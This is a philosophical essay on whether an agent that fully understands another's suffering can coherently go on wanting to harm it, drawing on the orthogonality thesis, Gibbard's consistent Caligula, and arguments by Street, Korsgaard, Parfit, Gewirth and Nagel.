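# Whether an Agent That Understands Others Can Coherently Keep Wanting to Harm Them

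## The question and its terms

Moral philosophers have long asked whether an agent that understands another mind can go on wanting to harm it, and psychologists and theorists of artificial agents now ask this too. George Orwell's *1984* (1949) contains a clear case, in which O'Brien interrogates a prisoner named Winston Smith. Guards beat Winston, men in white coats inject him, and questioners interrogate him in relays for ten or twelve hours. Winston comes to believe that O'Brien directs all of it, even when Winston screams, eats and sleeps. To time a man's pain like that, O'Brien would need a good idea of what each hour is like for him. Most readers will think O'Brien wicked, but it is harder to say whether he has made a mistake and, if so, what it is.

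Some people think that anyone who really grasps what his victim goes through has already grasped a reason to stop, so if he still wants to continue, he is either contradicting what he knows or keeping part of the truth from himself. Others think understanding and caring are separate, so O'Brien could know everything without contradicting himself. Philosophers also discuss a purer case, Caligula, an imagined sadist whose pleasure grows with his understanding. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "wanting to harm", "understanding" and "unstable" each have several meanings.

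### Ways of wanting harm

In this report, a *harmful preference* is any preference whose pursuit makes others worse off, whether or not the agent wants the harm. The definition is deliberately broad, and it covers the preferences of a burglar who hits a night watchman to get past him, a factory owner who dumps solvent into a river without thinking about the village downstream, and a man who torments his brother because he likes to see him cry.

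Only the man with the brother has a *malevolent preference*, a preference for another's suffering or loss as an end in itself. The burglar accepts harm as a means. He would use an unguarded window if he found one, and he may even regret harming the watchman. The factory owner shows *indifference*. He gives the villagers' welfare no weight as an end, though it may matter to him as a means, for instance if sick villagers could sue.

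We often can't tell from behavior alone which of these explains it. In *Understanding Sadism*, Jim Buhler (2025) gives the example of a bullfight crowd that looks sadistic, though a lack of empathy with the bull and a taste for impressive spectacle would explain its enjoyment quite well. Even O'Brien's motive is ambiguous. During the interrogation, Winston hears a voice, possibly O'Brien's, promise to save him and make him perfect. If the voice is O'Brien's, he could mean the pain as a kind of treatment. Punishment is ambiguous in the same way. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, distinguishes an agent who punishes to deter from a vengeful agent who values the wrongdoer's harm for itself.

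Sadism is the form of malevolence that aims at suffering. Buhler defines it as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some context. The sadist need not enjoy the suffering, so the definition includes someone who wants an enemy to suffer because he "deserves it" and merely finds it fair when it happens. But the agent must understand that the target is suffering and value the suffering itself, which is why Buhler doubts that a cat playing with a bird qualifies.

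*Spite* is the willingness to give something up so that another gets less. The aim is to make the victim lose something or to frustrate their wishes, whatever they feel about it. *I'll Show You*, an article on spite as an attitude, quotes Aristotle's description of a man who obstructs another's wishes with no gain to himself, just so that the other goes without. Macé and colleagues likewise define a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motive, under at least some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. The sacrifice helps distinguish spite from ordinary competition, since a runner who trains hard also leaves her rivals with less.

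In practice, sadism and spite often occur together. Buhler's example is someone who makes a show of eating meat because it upsets a vegetarian. But either can be satisfied without the other. Suppose a woman pays a clerk to lose her cousin's job application, and the cousin never learns that he was in the running. She has satisfied her spite, and nobody has suffered. Now suppose a poisoner gives a man a month of dread while all his plans succeed. A sadist would be content with that, but a purely spiteful agent would have gained nothing.

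This matters because an argument against one of these preferences may not apply to the others. Suppose someone proved that no one can vividly imagine another's agony and want more of it. That would rule out the knowing sadist, but not the woman with the clerk, who was never seeking agony, or the factory owner, as long as he simply did not care.

Ignorance also plays a different part in each case. The factory owner may find it convenient to know little about the village, whereas a sadist with a false belief about his victim may not be getting what he wants. In Philosophy Talk's *The Psychology of Cruelty*, Alison Gopnik argues that a cruel act generally aims at an emotional reaction, so the person who commits it recognizes the victim's humanity and tries to exploit it. She therefore rejects the idea that cruelty always begins with dehumanizing the victim. Sadists do seem to exist outside novels.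 The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* reports an experiment in which, among people with "dark" traits, only the sadists spent extra time and energy to blast an innocent opponent with noise.

### Understanding and caring

*Cognitive empathy* is accurately representing what another believes, wants and feels. *Affective empathy* is responding to another's feeling with a feeling in the same direction, such as distress at their distress. A swindler shows cognitive empathy when he works out that a widow is loneliest in the evening and telephones her then. If her loneliness also made him sad, he would have affective empathy too. A sadist's pleasure at a scream is a response to the victim's feeling, but it is not affective empathy because it runs in the opposite direction.

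The psychologist Paul Bloom (2014), in *Against Empathy*, calls cognitive empathy the more "coldblooded" of the two kinds. In Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), he calls it amoral, a form of intelligence that would help anyone who wants to improve the world but that successful con men also have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* similarly distinguishes gathering data about other people's experiences from using those data in ethical decisions.

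The con man may be able to imagine the widow's loneliness as well as know about it as a fact. Max Scheler argues in *The Nature of Sympathy* that one can go beyond judging that somebody is suffering, reproduce the person's experience in imagination, and still have no pity. He adds that novelists and historians need this gift to a high degree, but need not share the feelings they picture. It is a separate question whether imagining someone's experience in this way is *complete* understanding, and much of the argument that follows depends on the answer.

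Theorists of artificial agents draw a parallel distinction in more mechanical terms. A *world model* is the part of an agent that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI theory, illustrates the distinction with an agent that wants only paperclips. The agent uses its world model to predict how many paperclips a policy would produce, which is a factual question. Its preference for more paperclips over fewer is part of its utility function.

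Suppose a landlord can shut off a tenant's heating in winter. His world model predicts that he will gain 300 and the tenant will lose 500, both measured in money for simplicity. His utility is *u* = *x* + *wy*, where *x* is his own gain, *y* is the tenant's gain, and *w* is the weight he gives to the tenant. Leaving the heating on has a utility of zero.

- With *w* = 1 he cares about the tenant as much as about himself. Shutting off the heat scores 300 − 500 = −200, and he leaves it on.
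- With *w* = 0 he is indifferent. The score is 300, and he shuts it off.
- With *w* = −0.5 he is spiteful. The score is 300 + 250 = 550, and he shuts it off with more enthusiasm.

Now suppose that shutting off the heat would *cost* him 100. The indifferent landlord's score drops to −100, so he leaves the heat on, while the spiteful one still scores −100 + 250 = 150 and shuts it off. In a utility function, spite is this negative weight on the other's payoff. All three landlords have the same world model and agree on every number in it, and they would still agree if they were told more about the tenant. The example assumes that the weight *w* can stay the same while the world model improves, which anyone who thinks that understanding forces care will reject.

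### What "unstable" can mean

People who call a cruel preference unstable, or incoherent, may be making any of three quite different charges.

The most severe form of incoherence is that the agent's preferences contradict one another. *Formal coherence* means that they do not, and that one utility function can represent them all. Suppose a landlord prefers evicting his tenant to raising the rent, prefers raising the rent to doing nothing, and prefers doing nothing to evicting. No utility function can represent these preferences, because evicting would have to score higher than itself. A single goal can also contradict itself, as in Arbital's example of making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. A torturer who wants his victim dead by nightfall and in pain the next morning has the same problem. The spiteful landlord with *w* = −0.5 does not, because his formula gives every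 outcome exactly one number.

A milder charge is that the preference lacks *reflective stability*. A preference is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it after learning the relevant facts and examining the preference itself. A man who wants to ruin his neighbor because he believes the neighbor poisoned his dog may be coherent. But his preference is not reflectively stable if he would drop it on learning that the dog ate a poisonous toadstool.

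Two habits can protect a preference from this sort of test. *Information suppression* is avoiding, ignoring or not seeking facts about those one harms, as when a mine owner never visits the mine. *Self-deception* is holding a false or slanted belief because one wants to believe it, despite having evidence against it. The same owner might persuade himself that the miners are content even though he has their complaints on his desk.

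According to a well-known argument, capable agents will tend to keep their goals. In an example on Arbital, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees the murders and judges them by his current values. By the same reasoning, a cruel agent would refuse a pill that made it kind. This seems right, except for agents that have wishes about their own goals, such as a cruel man who also wants to become compassionate. But the argument covers only changes that the agent foresees and can decline. It doesn't rule out that a torturer who studies his victim to hurt him more effectively could become less cruel as a result, without foreseeing or choosing the change.

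The third and weakest charge, *psychological difficulty*, is that a preference is hard to keep because of how a particular mind is built, not because it contains a contradiction. Suppose a new prison guard wants to hurt an inmate but vomits when he hears the screams. A month later he no longer vomits. Buhler lists repeated exposure to suffering among the plausible risk factors for sadism, since habituation may leave a person's empathy too weak to hold back a cruel impulse. If that is what happened to the guard, he lost the reaction that had made his preference hard to keep, but he learned nothing that bears on whether to hurt people.

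### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement of the view that an agent can understand others without caring about them is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (a goal the agent has for its own sake). In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change the position on the other.

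Bostrom supports the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but he argues that it could hold even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might still have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might become enormously intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers build more into it. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, O'Brien could be irrational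 in some richer sense and the orthogonality thesis would still hold.

That makes the thesis less decisive here than it first looks. If understanding a victim means predicting what he will feel and do, then it is part of what Bostrom calls "intelligence", and the thesis directly implies that an agent could have a great deal of it and be cruel. But Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts which move anyone who *fully* comprehends them, and he protects the thesis by supposing that a very intelligent agent might lack the faculty to comprehend them that way. Someone who thinks that O'Brien fails to comprehend Winston's pain in this full sense can therefore accept both the thesis and Bostrom's defence of it.

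The thesis is also about what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom says that most combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, but adds that any particular one may still be hard to build. Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the claim from a strong one. The weak form is that at least one agent with such a combination exists among all possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent needs no special defect, such as a blind spot that stops it from noticing how pointless its goal is. Finding a thousand remorseful torturers would not refute either form, because humans are only a small family of minds. A proof of the thesis would not show how often knowing cruelty occurs.

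Bostrom admits exceptions, noting that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for very long. Someone who wants to use this example to argue that an agent cannot understand others and keep wanting to harm them needs to show that the wish to harm is relevantly like the wish to be stupid. Some writers on learning agents try to do roughly this by arguing that modeling other minds well also changes an agent's goals.

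### Four questions for each case

Arguments about the knowing sadist draw on imagined emperors, formal models, laboratory subjects, mass murderers and language models. The same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Does the agent model the victim accurately?
2. Does the harmful preference last once it does?
3. What keeps the preference in place?
4. If the preference goes, does its loss reveal a contradiction?

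The question about accuracy has to come first, because a cruel person who believes his victims hardly feel anything is not an example of knowing cruelty, however persistent his cruelty is. Whether a preference lasts is harder to establish, at least for real people, because nobody can give a murderer complete knowledge of his victims and see whether his preference changes. The third question matters because a preference may last for reasons that favor either side. A preference that persists only while the agent avoids thinking about its effects gives some support to the view that cruelty needs ignorance, but one that persists while the agent attends closely to them does not.

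The fourth term, "coherently," is the easiest to get wrong. When a man learns what he has done and can no longer bear to do it, this doesn't prove that his cruelty was incoherent all along, though it is natural to think so. It may have been, but he may instead have had a false belief, been squeamish, or had another desire that eventually outweighed his desire to be cruel. Desires can conflict without being incoherent. For example, a man who wants a drink and also wants to stay sober can still rank the ways his evening could go from best to worst without contradicting himself.

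## Caligula, the imagined consistent sadist

In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines a perfectly consistent Caligula whose one policy in life is to make other people suffer as much as possible. The historical Caligula, who ruled Rome from AD 37 to 41, was cruel but not single-minded. Suetonius reports that he liked to watch torture over lunch, but also that he mourned his sister extravagantly and spoiled a racehorse.

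Gibbard meant Caligula as a problem for Christine Korsgaard's Kantian view that anyone who thinks consistently about what to do is committed to valuing humanity, in other people as well as in herself. Consistency seems too weak to establish this. A ruler who is committed both to torturing his prisoners and to sparing them can become consistent by dropping either commitment. Caligula keeps the commitment to torture and drops everything that conflicts with it. If he is consistent, Korsgaard must be relying on something besides consistency.

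A consistent sadist could still be ignorant, so Caligula's consistency alone doesn't make his a case of *knowing* cruelty. Mitchell (2023), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, describes a similar character who is ideally coherent, well informed and imaginative, and whose own values give him reason to creep up on people at night and slash them to pieces. Suppose Caligula has the same advantages, so that he knows what his prisoners feel and can picture it vividly.

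Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, remarks that it is virtually impossible to meet a real person whose values are completely coherent. Caligula is therefore a useful example, because he lacks the inconsistency we would normally look for first in a cruel man's thinking. The example may also distort our reaction to him, since some of our conviction that he has gone wrong could come from expecting an inconsistency that Gibbard has ruled out.

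### Reasons built from an agent's own values

Caligula also threatens constructivism, a wider family of theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists think that truths about what we ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. They deny that such truths exist independently of anyone's reasoning.

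Korsgaard is the best-known Kantian constructivist. Sharon Street defends Humean constructivism in "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) and "What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?" (2010). She starts from the "practical standpoint", the point of view of any creature that takes some things to be good or bad, required or optional. On her view, an agent has a reason to do something when this conclusion follows from the agent's own standpoint together with the non-evaluative facts.

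This view is less permissive than "do whatever you feel like", because people can be wrong about their own reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adapts one of Street's examples, in which a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately. She has a reason to take a plane, even though she doesn't realize that only a plane will get her there fast enough. In another example, a woman thinks she should eat a bowl of chili and that she should live a long and healthy life, but she is allergic to the nuts in the chili. Street says the judgment about her life takes priority because it is more deeply hers, in that it supports and is supported by many other things she cares about.

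An ordinary cruel man may therefore have good reason to stop, even by his own standards. Suppose he enjoys tormenting his brother but also loves their mother, and doesn't know that the quarrels are making her ill. If he cares about her more deeply than he enjoys the cruelty, his own values may imply that he should leave his brother alone, even though he doesn't realize it.

Caligula either has no mother or sees her only as another possible victim. He can still make mistakes, but only about how to cause suffering. If he plans to pour what he thinks is an agonizing poison into the wine at a banquet, but the bottle contains a sedative, he has a reason to find another bottle. If someone told him about the mistake, the guests would suffer. More information improves his plans, and nothing in Street's theory makes it likely to change his aim.

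### Why Street accepts him

Street discusses Caligula in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She calls him an "ideally coherent eccentric", along with harmless characters such as a man devoted to counting blades of grass. She accepts her theory's implication that such a Caligula, if he existed, would have reason to torture people.

Most readers find this hard to accept. Street answers that they are picturing a human sadist, and that the coherent Caligula, fully imagined, is far stranger. I think Gibbard's description supports her. A human sadist usually wants to be present for the suffering. Caligula has no reason to prefer a scream he hears to one he doesn't, so he would leave his prisoner alone if he could use the time to revise the grain tariffs and starve a province. If a rival would make a crueler emperor, Caligula would give him the throne. He has no favorite victims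 and spares nobody out of affection. Our confident judgments about cruelty come from dealing with people, who don't behave this way.

Some evidence suggests that strangeness affects such judgments. Barros cites experiments, including one by Khoo and Knobe (2016), in which participants often denied that one side of a moral disagreement had to be wrong, especially when the two sides came from distant cultures. If Caligula counts as culturally distant, many people might not find Street's verdict so outrageous. But Barros concedes that nobody has run the experiment with Caligula, and that a large minority in the existing studies still insisted that one side had to be wrong. Caligula, who lives for others' agony, is also a much more extreme case than a member of a remote culture.

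Street's paper takes its title from Parfit's man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays. Street answers the charge that he is irrational by describing his case in more detail. If his preferences flip at midnight, on Tuesday he is furious with his earlier self for scheduling a painful operation that day, and he is something like two agents fighting over one body. If he instead stays indifferent throughout Tuesday, he meets the pain calmly, like a monk walking on hot coals, and it is no longer obvious that he suffers in the ordinary way or that his preference is irrational.

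*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) makes the good objection that the calm man's Tuesdays really do feel different, so he may be responding to that and not to the day of the week. We can remove the difference by supposing that he must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, where a machine causes the Tuesday suffering and also makes him believe it is Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday suffering, he wasn't indifferent to Tuesday suffering, and if he chooses the Tuesday suffering, he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

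Extra detail can be just as misleading in Caligula's case. If we imagine that he hears screams as a kind of music and never quite registers the pain behind them, he becomes less shocking, but he no longer understands his victims. Street doesn't need that detail. The tariffs and the throne make Caligula's motives strange without limiting what he knows. They don't remove the feature that bothers her critics, which is that he understands exactly what agony is and takes it as a reason to cause more.

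### Incoherent, mistaken or neither

Korsgaard concludes that Caligula is incoherent. She says the same of a Mafioso who lives by his gang's code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her view is that he can't justify his conduct on principles that apply to everyone, and so fails as a rational agent. If she is right, a cruel agent who knew every fact about his victims would still be making an error in reasoning. Some critics say that her argument only works because she assumes, without saying so, that humanity is valuable. If they are right, she needs an extra premise, as Gibbard's example suggests.

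Even if Korsgaard is right, incoherence might not give a cruel man a reason to be kind. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges both that he ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that he ought to have the salad rather than the soup. On Street's theory, neither counts as a genuine judgment, so he seems to have no reason to eat either dish. Similarly, if a torturer judges with equal conviction that he ought to continue and that he ought to stop, and nothing else he values settles the matter, he seems to have no reason to stop. Korsgaard could answer that the value of humanity is special because nobody can value anything without it. The main question about her positive argument is whether that is true.

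Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, can grant that Caligula is coherent and still say that he is wrong. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, writes that he doesn't "see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong". He thinks we all have reasons to want to prevent future pain, whatever we care about. He compares such truths with the fact that two plus two must equal four. We may be unable to explain them by anything more basic, but he doesn't think that casts serious doubt on them.

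In Parfit's view, Caligula's mistake isn't a false belief about his prisoners. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater. Parfit suggests that Hume used "reason" to mean the abilities that lead us to true beliefs, and may have meant only that such preferences can't be false. We can still have strong reasons not to have them. Similarly, Caligula could predict every groan correctly and still fail to see what the groans give him reason to do.

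Street asks how realists know that *they* are the ones who see which values are true. There are many coherent sets of values, and evolution or upbringing might have given us any of them, including Caligula's. Street says a realist who simply insists that her set is the true one is like someone who insists that she has won the New York Lottery when all she has done is buy a ticket. This comparison seems weaker than it first looks, because a lottery is designed to give every ticket the same chance, and nothing similar forces us to think that "pain is good" is as likely to be true as "pain is bad". But Caligula could make the same argument with the two claims reversed, and the realist would have no reply that Caligula must accept.

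On Street's view, Caligula is coherent and, by his own standards, not mistaken. Saying that he has a reason to torture means that torture serves what he values, not that he has permission to do it. His prisoners have reasons to escape or kill him, and so does anyone who cares about them. Barros argues that when we oppose someone like Caligula without accusing him of an error, we are usually trying to change his behavior or his values, and that our own values can justify this. But we can't truthfully tell him that he has missed something, and some constructivists find that unacceptable. Barros mentions attempts to find a "minimal core" of reasons shared by all agents, or grounds for expecting rational agents to converge.

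### Whether Caligula could find out that he is wrong

The realist verdict also suggests an objection to the orthogonality thesis. Suppose cruelty is wrong as a matter of fact. Intelligent agents are good at discovering facts, so a sufficiently intelligent Caligula would discover that cruelty is wrong, and he would stop being cruel.

The trouble with the argument is its last step, from knowing that torture is wrong to no longer wanting to torture. Suppose Caligula reads Parfit, can't find a flaw, and adds "torture is wrong" to the facts he knows. He could now teach the subject, but it isn't clear why he would stop torturing people.

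Korsgaard similarly asks realists how the wrongness of deception, if it is simply a fact, could bind or motivate anyone. According to John Rawls, Kant raised the same objection to earlier philosophers who thought that reason perceives moral truths. Such truths, Kant objected, would guide only people who already wanted to be guided by them. Mitchell likewise argues that facts independent of everyone's evaluations are cut off from our natural sources of motivation. Mitchell favors Street's theory on this point because it builds an agent's reasons out of things the agent already cares about. For the same reason, however, the theory offers no hope of reforming Caligula.

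A realist can reply that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least slightly moved by the judgment, so a Caligula who treats the wrongness of cruelty as just another fact hasn't really judged it to be wrong. That may be correct, but the objection still fails, because a huge desire to go on can outweigh a slight motive to stop. The reply also means that discovering cruelty is wrong requires being moved by that truth as well as working it out. An agent might have all of what Bostrom calls intelligence and still never make that discovery.

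The realist could instead accept that Caligula knows cruelty is wrong and doesn't care, and call him irrational for it. I find this the more natural reply for someone with Parfit's views. It is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, though, because calling a clever, cruel agent irrational doesn't imply that there won't be one.

### "Evil be thou my good"

Knowing that something is evil might even be part of its attraction. In *Paradise Lost*, Milton's Satan considers repenting, decides that he can't, and says, "Evil be thou my good." Many philosophers have thought there is something wrong with this idea because of an old thesis, the guise of the good, which holds that whatever anyone wants, they want as good in some way.

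Elizabeth Anscombe gives a reason to believe it in *Intention* (1957). Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose and not because anything about it attracts him. Anscombe thinks we would not understand what he is telling us. If he says instead that he likes the rich river smell, we can stop asking why he wants it. He may be wrong that the smell is worth having, but he does have to find something attractive about the mud.

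Anscombe doesn't think this makes Satan unintelligible. If he says that what's good about a thing is that it's bad, we can ask what is good about its being bad. He might answer that goodness is feeble and slavish, and that by choosing evil he keeps his freedom and refuses to submit his will. Milton's Satan gives a similar answer in the next lines, saying that through evil he at least shares an empire with the king of Heaven.

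In "The Guise of the Good" (1992), David Velleman objects that this Satan isn't very satanic, because he loves the good and is only mistaken about where to find it. The Satan we ought to fear wants what he *correctly* believes to be bad. Velleman thinks such a desire is possible because wanting something means regarding it as something to be brought about, and we can do that without judging it to be good.

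If Velleman is right, the guise of the good is false and can't be used against Caligula. If Anscombe is right, whether it can be used against him depends on how much "good" means. It can't mean morally good, since people often want a third slice of cake while thinking it greedy. If it only means attractive in some respect, then Caligula needs to be able to say what he sees in suffering. He might say that it is magnificent, or that nothing else is so intense. Both answers are horrible, but we can understand them, and neither contradicts anything he knows about how his prisoners feel.

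An answer of this sort can, however, show that the agent wasn't after suffering in the first place. Anscombe's Satan wants independence, and evil is his way of getting it. If God offered him complete independence on the condition that he never hurt anyone, he ought to be tempted, so his preference may not be malevolent in the sense used here. We could test an emperor similarly by offering him a drug that gives him the same thrill with no victims. If he takes it and closes the dungeon, he wanted the thrill. But another emperor might refuse it because nobody would be in pain. The suffering itself attracts him, as stamps attract a collector, and he wants it as an end, so he satisfies the guise of the good and is still a sadist. On its plausible reading, then, the thesis excludes only malice that has no appeal at all for the person who feels it.

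### Whether describing him shows that he is possible

Caligula's preferences are coherent in the formal sense. Of any two outcomes, he prefers the one in which other people suffer more. If we can measure amounts of suffering, his preferences can't run in a circle the way the landlord's preferences about evicting his tenant did, so one set of numbers can represent everything he wants.

But Caligula is also supposed to understand his victims fully, and we have only been told that a consistent sadist could do this. Telling a story without an obvious contradiction doesn't prove much about what is possible. A novelist could write a convincing book about a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, even though Euclid proved that there isn't one. People can also understand every word of a description without realizing that it describes something impossible. Before anyone knew what water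 was made of, a person could describe water that contained no hydrogen and not notice anything wrong.

Someone who thinks that full understanding brings compassion with it will say that "he understands their agony completely and wants more of it" describes something impossible, just as "she found the largest prime" does. Gibbard's example of Caligula can't refute this person, because it assumes that someone can fully understand others' agony without feeling compassion. The example works better against the view that consistency by itself leads to morality, because a defender of that view must at least explain what is inconsistent about Caligula.

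Still, I don't think this leaves the two sides even. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime by showing that any finite list of primes leaves at least one out. Anyone who says Caligula is impossible needs a similar proof that a mind which accurately represents another's pain must, for that reason alone, want it to stop. The fact that most of us can't imagine being like him isn't enough, because most of us can't imagine wanting to count blades of grass all day either, and Street's grass-counter doesn't seem to be contradicting himself.

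## The torturer and his victim's reasons

Even if a knowing sadist is possible, he might still be making a mistake. Three philosophers have argued that a torturer who understands his victim has a reason to stop, and that he reasons badly if he denies it. In their example, a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The man understands the question and knows he would hate it, but he carries on.

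Alan Gewirth's argument starts from the fact that the torturer acts for purposes. Thomas Nagel's starts from the torturer's knowledge that he is one person among many, and Christine Korsgaard's from the fact that the torturer understood the question. Critics reject a step in each argument.

### Gewirth on what every agent must claim

Gewirth's argument, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), has no moral premise for the torturer to refuse. He reasons from inside the agent's own point of view, about what anyone who acts at all has to accept. Toddington quotes Gewirth's own summary in three stages, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives a compact version. Spelled out a little further, and put in the torturer's mouth, the argument runs:

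1. I act for purposes, and I regard them as good, at least good enough to act on.
2. I can't achieve any purpose without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so I must regard these as goods I can't do without.
3. So I must claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them from me. *(Critics reject this step.)*
4. My sufficient reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
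5. Every other agent has the same sufficient reason, so I must accept that every agent has the right.

Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. "Generic" refers to what successful action in general requires. In Per Bauhn's (2024) formulation, every agent should act in accord with her own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people she acts on. The torturer takes freedom and well-being from his victim and, if the third step is sound, can't avoid claiming a right to both for himself.

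The last two steps are harder to reject than they look. Suppose the torturer says that he has these rights because he is an officer, and his victim is nobody. Gewirth can ask whether he would give up his claim to them if he lost his commission. He would not, because he would still need freedom and well-being to do anything at all, so his rank is not his reason for claiming the rights.

The problem comes earlier, in the step from "I need this" to "others owe me this". A chess player needs her queen and will do a great deal to keep it, but she doesn't think her opponent owes it to her. Bernard Williams made this sort of objection to Gewirth. I can strongly want nobody to interfere with me and still not lay down a rule for everyone else, and being an agent doesn't force me to lay one down. The torturer can take this view of his whole life. If someone stronger catches him, he will scream and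 try to bribe the guards, but he won't say that they are wronging him.

Gewirth answers that a man who refuses to say that others ought to leave him his freedom must think they are permitted to take it, which conflicts with his belief that he has to have it. But the torturer can refuse to judge either what others ought to do or what they are permitted to do, and still protect himself.

Few cruel people manage to live that way. A torturer who complains that his own trial was unfair, or that the ministry has cheated him of his pension, is already claiming rights, so Gewirth doesn't need the third step of his argument against him. If this torturer can't name a relevant difference between himself and his victim, he is inconsistent, but Gewirth hasn't shown that every possible torturer is.

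### Nagel on being one person among others

Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) puts the victim's question at the center. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains the distinction he uses. A *subjective* reason belongs to one person. If there is a reason for anyone to promote her *own* happiness, then mine gives me something to do and gives you nothing to do. An *objective* reason is common property. If there is a reason for anyone to promote *any* person's happiness, mine gives you a reason too. Nagel argues that all subjective reasons have objective counterparts. In the torturer's case:

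1. If a stranger tormented me, I would resent it as well as dislike it.
2. To resent it is to think that he has a reason to stop, and the reason is simply that I don't like it.
3. To that stranger I am just someone. So I take my dislike to be a reason for other people because it is a person's dislike, not because it is mine.
4. I am one person among others who are equally real.
5. So my victim's dislike is a reason for me to stop. If I can find no reason in it, my view of myself from the inside has come apart from my view of myself as one person among others, and this is irrational. *(Critics reject the claim that the split is irrational.)*

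A torturer might reject Nagel's argument at the start by denying that he would resent being tortured. He would hate it and fight it, he says, but would have no complaint against the man doing it. He made the same reply to Gewirth. It works less well here because Nagel treats resentment as an especially clear sign of something deeper.

Nagel calls the deeper failure practical solipsism. Unlike an ordinary solipsist, who doubts that other minds exist, a practical solipsist believes in them but can't make the same kind of judgment about them that he makes about himself. Suppose a guard sees on a security screen that a man's coat has caught fire, and he sees no reason for anyone to do anything. Then he notices that the camera is pointing at him, and he sees an excellent reason to put the fire out. He has learned that he is the man on the screen, but nothing new about fire or how much burns hurt.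 On Nagel's view, learning whose coat is burning can't create a reason to act if there was none before.

The example is persuasive, but an egoist can reply that he cared only about which person it was. He may add that people often view the same thing differently without being irrational. A map of a town and the view from a bedroom window differ because the map has no "here" on it, and neither is false. The torturer can accept that his victim is exactly as real as he is, describe both of them accurately from outside, and still be moved only by the pain he is going to feel himself. To call this irrational, Nagel needs the principle that a judgment about what to do must still move us when we leave out who is who. The egoist already denies something very close to this principle.

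A stranger kind of torturer has no such split. R. M. Hare used the word "fanatic" for someone who would apply a terrible principle even to himself, such as a Nazi who sincerely agrees that he should be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. A sadist of this kind would hold that everyone's pain ought to be increased, including his own. He already sees himself as one person among others. Nagel could reply that even this man dislikes his own pain and so has some reason to end it, and that other people's dislike of their pain is therefore a reason to end theirs. The fanatic would probably agree but say that his principle outweighs these reasons.

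Nagel later withdrew part of his conclusion. In a postscript to the book, he allowed that a person's own reasons may keep some force independent of the shared ones. In *The View from Nowhere* he went further, saying that a man who longs to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to do it while nobody else has a reason to help. But, as Korsgaard reports, Nagel made no such concession about pain, and he still called suffering "a bad thing, period, and not just for the sufferer". The victim's case depends only on that reason being shared, so it holds even if the torturer claims a personal reason to torture like the climber's reason to climb.

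### Korsgaard on hearing the question

Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, as discussed earlier in connection with Caligula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites critics who object that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. A rescue, for example, is valuable only because someone was drowning, but the drowning is not valuable.

Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures of 1992 that became a book in 1996, admits that even if the argument works it doesn't reach the victim. Consistency can make me grant that your humanity matters to you as mine matters to me, and that your desires are reasons for you. It can't make them reasons for me. People always bring this objection against Nagel and Gewirth, she says, and in one sense they are right. She therefore gives up on consistency at this point and attacks the assumption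 that reasons are private property. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. No language can be private in principle. If I call a sensation "S", and all that makes it S is that I feel like saying "S", then I can never be wrong, and the word means nothing. (This is one reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's private language argument.)
2. Reasons resemble meanings here. To call something a reason is to say that someone *should* act on it, and he must be able to fail. So reasons can't be private in principle either.
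3. People who know a language can hardly hear its words as noise. If I tell you to picture a yellow spot, you will picture one unless you actively resist.
4. So when the victim asks his question, the torturer has to think about it. In doing so he acknowledges that the victim is someone, and he now has a reason to stop. *(Critics reject the move from understanding the victim's reason to having it.)*

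To show that people share reasons, Korsgaard describes a student who comes to a teacher's office and asks to talk. The teacher has to finish a letter and go home, so they settle on three o'clock the next day. Korsgaard says they have reasoned together and reached one decision. An egoist has to say that each withdrew into private thought, added up his own reasons and announced a result, and that the two results happened to match.

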